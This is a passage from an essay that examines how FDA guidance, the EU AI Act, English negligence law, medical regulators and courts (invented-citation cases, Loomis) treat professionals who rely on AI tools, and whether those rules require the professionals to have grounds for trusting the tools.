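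The oncologist's system can't qualify, because it reads an image of a slide. Its manufacturer therefore has to satisfy the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. These rules roughly resemble the epistemic-justification condition, since either the doctor can assess the advice or an agency oversees its source. But manufacturers can bring many devices to market by showing that they are substantially equivalent to devices already on sale, from which the oncologist may learn little about how often the system is wrong for patients like hers.

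The FDA issued new guidance on the exemption on 6 January 2026 and replaced it on 29 January. The current version, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), is not legally binding, but it shows how the agency reads the law. A doctor can independently review the software's advice without following every calculation. The FDA (2026) recommends that manufacturers describe in plain language how they developed the software, what data they used and how well it performed in clinical studies, so that a doctor can judge whether the results apply to her patients. Most of this is the outside evidence that computational reliabilists ask for. The software should also show which information about the individual patient it had and which was missing. For example, a program that lists treatments for kidney failure would show how the patient's results match the practice guidelines and point out any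 missing test.

The FDA doesn't think doctors can review advice independently when they have no time. It explains that automation bias increases in urgent situations because the user can't adequately consider other information. A program that predicts heart attacks and strokes from blood pressure, smoking and similar facts may escape enforcement, but not if it predicts them for the next 24 hours. A sepsis alarm is a regulated device for the same reason. *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a summary by the law firm Covington, notes that the 2022 guidance had already excluded time-critical decisions under a different part of the test, and that the FDA still hasn't said when a decision counts as time-critical.

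The 2026 guidance is more lenient about software that gives a single recommendation. The FDA still thinks such software falls outside the exemption, but it doesn't intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Spitzer and colleagues' experiment with radiologists suggests that a list of options may be no safer than a single recommendation, despite the worry that doctors will accept a single one too readily.

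A more serious weakness is that the test concerns what the manufacturer intends and makes possible, so a doctor can still rely on exempt software without reading the description of the data. The statute allows the government to bring exempt software back under regulation if using it would be reasonably likely to have serious consequences for health. In deciding this, the government must consider whether professionals have a reasonable opportunity to review the basis for the advice.

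On 18 August 2026 the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how it should regulate medical devices that use generative AI. The request changed no rules. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the FDA proposes to assess risk by how independently a device acts and how consequential a wrong output would be. The Chamber is a business lobby and supports this approach. A device that only advises a doctor would presumably count as less independent than one that places orders itself, even if the doctor can't tell when the advice is wrong.

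### Human oversight in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop such systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override that output. Providers must also enable them to remain aware of "the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output", which the Act calls automation bias. Article 26 requires deployers, such as hospitals, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

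These articles require much more than a signature. An overseer who met them would know most of what a user needs to know about her tool, and her hospital would have to choose someone with the power to reject its output. But she might still be unable to tell whether "high risk" was right for a particular patient. The Act relies on its separate requirements for accuracy and testing to address that.

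Neither article applies yet. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, mainly because the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were late.

| Duty | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Support the development of staff's AI literacy | In force, in a weaker form since 27 July 2026 |
| Oversight of high-risk systems in areas such as employment, credit and law enforcement | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
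| Oversight of high-risk systems in regulated products, including medical devices | Postponed to 2 August 2028 |

The delay for medical devices is one year, according to *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, a guide by the law firm Cooley. If a company has put a type of system on the market before the relevant date, the Act will generally apply to it only once its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The European Commission can also limit Article 14 for products whose own safety laws offer equivalent protection. It can't limit Article 26 in this way, so a hospital could still have to find a competent overseer.

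The literacy duty is the only one of these that now applies to the oncologist's hospital. The original version required organisations to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy as far as they could. They must now "take measures to support" it, but don't have to "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". A hospital could probably comply by offering a good course, even if the oncologist learned nothing about the system she uses. The European Union says it relaxed the duty because strict obligations didn't suit every organisation and were a burden on small ones.

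European data protection law has an older rule that gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based *solely* on automated processing if it significantly affects them. A company might try to avoid this rule by having an employee approve each result, but the EU's Court of Justice made that harder in its 2023 *SCHUFA* ruling. It held that a credit agency's score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. The court considered how much the score influenced the lender, which is a better test than whether a person signed.

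### Can a doctor be negligent for ignoring a better tool?

A patient whose doctor missed a cancer might complain that the doctor should have used a tool that would have found it. Berz (2026) examines this complaint under English law in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* and concludes that doctors currently have no general duty to use or follow AI, even when it is more accurate than the average doctor.

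In England, a doctor isn't negligent if she follows a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts as proper (*Bolam*, 1957). The House of Lords added in *Bolitho* (1997) that this opinion must have a logical basis. An entire profession can therefore be wrong to keep ignoring a useful technology, and Berz accepts that a doctor could in principle be liable for not using an accurate tool.

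Such a duty is hard to establish when a system is opaque and its performance is uncertain. A doctor can't reasonably judge how often a system will be wrong in her hospital if she knows nothing about the data behind it, and some systems do far worse on real patients than in development. She also needs to know whether the system would improve on her own decisions. Berz cites a study in which groups of AI models were more accurate than 85% of doctors on written cases, but the remaining doctors, roughly one in seven, had no clear reason to defer.

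Berz would recognise a duty to use a tool once regulators have approved it, a body such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) has recommended it, and doctors have enough information about its purpose, data and limits. A doctor who didn't use it would have to explain why. She could say that the patient refused or was unlike the people the developers designed the tool for, but "mere unease" wouldn't be enough.

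Berz adds that a doctor has a duty to *follow* a particular result only if she can understand in clinical terms why the system produced it, for instance from a heatmap. This condition is doubtful, because a heatmap rarely shows that a result is right. If NICE had recommended a system and studies showed that it was usually right when it disagreed with doctors like her, she would have a good reason to follow it without a heatmap.

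The patient must also prove that the tool would probably have made a difference. In the earlier example, the expert is right 80% of the time and the tool is right 90% of the time. The tool would have corrected 90% of her mistakes if the two erred independently, and 60% if they shared many mistakes. Both figures are above the 50% that a civil claim requires. Berz points out that judges are reluctant to treat statistics about a population as proof about one person. But sometimes an expert witness could run the tool on the patient's stored scan, if the same version was still available. The patient would find it harder to show that the doctor acted unreasonably in not using the tool.

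Doctors can also be negligent for following a tool. Relying on one that NICE has recommended would normally be reasonable, but not if the doctor used it for a purpose or a group of patients that nobody had tested it on, or ignored signs that it was wrong. If a hospital fails to keep the records it should, a court may draw conclusions against it. Berz writes that people who use a black box may not be permitted to avoid responsibility by pointing to its opacity.

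Berz says that part of what matters is "whether the clinician had reason to trust it". This is very close to the epistemic-justification condition. But negligence law compensates people for harm, and the patient in variant B suffered none, so she would have no claim however careless her oncologist had been.

### What medical regulators tell doctors

Professional regulators can act even when no one has been injured. In Britain, the General Medical Council tells doctors that they remain responsible for the decisions they take when using AI. Ahpra, which regulates health professionals in Australia, takes a similar position in its 2024 guidance. It adds that practitioners must apply their own judgement to a tool's output even if the authorities have approved the tool.

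These statements specify who is accountable for a decision, but not how good that person's grounds for it must be, or what a doctor should do if, like the oncologist, she can't judge the algorithm's output.

The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license American doctors, was more specific in its 2024 guidance on AI. It advised that a doctor who follows an AI recommendation should be prepared to give a rationale. If she has none, her conduct may fall below the standard of care even when the outcome is good. Clifford would have judged variant B in almost exactly this way. The guidance leaves open what counts as a rationale, but a sound study of similar patients should be enough.

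### Lawyers and invented cases

Courts have been much stricter with lawyers who cite cases that don't exist. In *Ayinde*, the barrister for a homeless man challenging a London council cited five invented cases. She denied having used AI. When the High Court first dealt with the matter in spring 2025, the judge thought that one of her legal arguments was reasonable and that the problem was the fake case she cited to support it. He still ordered the barrister and the law centre that had instructed her to pay £2,000 each.

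In June 2025 a more senior panel of the High Court considered the case again, along with *Al-Haroun*, a claim against a Qatari bank. The claimant's solicitor had submitted 45 citations, 18 of them to cases that didn't exist. The claimant had done the research himself using AI, and the solicitor had relied on it without checking. The judges referred both lawyers to their regulators. They held that lawyers have a professional duty to check AI research against authoritative sources before using it in their work, whether they or someone else did the research.

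American courts have reached similar conclusions:

- In *Johnson v. Dunn* (July 2025), a lawyer defending a former head of Alabama's prisons added citations from ChatGPT to two motions without checking them. The judge publicly reprimanded him and two colleagues whose names were on the motions, removed all three from the case and referred them to the state bar. She thought that fines weren't deterring lawyers.
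- In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (September 2025), a Californian appeal court fined a lawyer $10,000 because 21 of the 23 quotations from cases in his opening brief were fabricated. He had used ChatGPT to improve his writing and other AI programs to look for errors, but hadn't read the result before filing it. The court said that lawyers must personally read and verify every citation.
- In *Fletcher v. Experian* (February 2026), a federal appeal court ordered a lawyer to pay $2,500 over a brief that contained fabricated quotations, and indicated that she would probably have received a lighter penalty if she had been more candid.

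These rulings require lawyers to check the output itself. A lawyer can't defend citing an invented case by showing that her research tool is usually accurate. This rule is fair for citations because looking one up takes a minute. A signature counts for little without that check. The two colleagues in *Johnson* got into trouble because they had put their names to something they hadn't checked.

Lawyers can sometimes rely on a tool's track record instead. The American Bar Association's *Formal Opinion 512* (2024) says how much a lawyer must verify depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer who uses AI to summarise many contracts may not have to read them all, provided she has already tested the tool on a smaller set and found it accurate. She would then have grounds for believing the tool is reliable, which is the other way to meet the epistemic-justification condition.

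### Judges and the *Loomis* case

In 2013, a Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis with the help of a risk score that nobody in court could fully examine. Prosecutors had linked Loomis to a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part in it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing from a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. A program called COMPAS rated him a high risk for reoffending, and the judge mentioned the score when sentencing him to six years in prison followed by five years of supervision.

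Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process. The company that made COMPAS treated its method as a trade secret, so he couldn't challenge the score's scientific validity. He also objected that the score was based on data about groups and took his sex into account. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected his appeal, reasoning that he could check the information that went into the score, since most of it came from his own answers and public records. But the program could still have handled correct answers wrongly, and he couldn't check that.

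The court still barred judges from using the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it required them to give independent reasons for the sentence. Reports that contain a score must also carry warnings, including that the method is secret, that nobody had yet validated the program on Wisconsin's population, and that some studies had raised questions about whether it disproportionately rated minority offenders as high-risk.

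These warnings are useful defeaters, but it's unclear how a judge should act on them. If nobody has shown that the score works in Wisconsin, she doesn't know how much weight it deserves, if any. The sentencing judge later said that he had used the score to corroborate his own findings and would have given Loomis the same sentence without it. But a score can corroborate a finding only if it is reliable. Justice Shirley Abrahamson of the Wisconsin Supreme Court wrote in a separate opinion that the court's own lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem.

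In 2017 the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case. Some later rulings were more favourable to defendants. That year, a Kansas appeal court decided in *State v. Walls* that a man was entitled to see the full risk assessment a judge had used to set the terms of his probation. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeal court gave a defendant's experts access to the source code of a program that had analysed DNA evidence against him. Such access lets a defendant look for mistakes, but finding out how often a program is right requires testing it.

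Judges have since had their own trouble with generative AI. In 2025 two federal judges, one in New Jersey and one in Mississippi, withdrew rulings that contained serious errors. They later told the Senate that an intern had used ChatGPT in one case and a law clerk had used Perplexity in the other, and that the drafts had gone out before the usual checks.

### Where the rules ask for grounds

| Rule | What it demands | Does it require the expert to have grounds? |
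|---|---|---|
| FDA exemption | Software that lets a professional review the basis for its advice | No, only the opportunity to get them |
| AI Act, once the oversight duties apply | A competent overseer who can override the system | Partly, since she must be able to understand its limits |
| English negligence law | Reasonable care, with compensation only for harm | Yes, to a reasonable standard |
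| British and Australian medical guidance | A doctor who takes responsibility and uses her judgement | Not explicitly |
| American medical boards' guidance | A rationale for following the advice | Yes, even if the outcome is good |
| Rulings on invented citations | A lawyer who has checked each citation | Yes, for the output itself |
| *Loomis* | Warnings, and independent reasons for the sentence | For the sentence, but not for the score |

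The rules on citations match the epistemic-justification condition most closely, and they are also the easiest to enforce. Anyone can look up a case and discover that it doesn't exist, which exposes a lawyer's failure to check even if her argument was sound. An oncologist's failure to ask for a validation study wouldn't show in her patient's file. The file would contain a plausible result, a sensible treatment and a doctor's signature, and would look much the same in variant B as in variant A.
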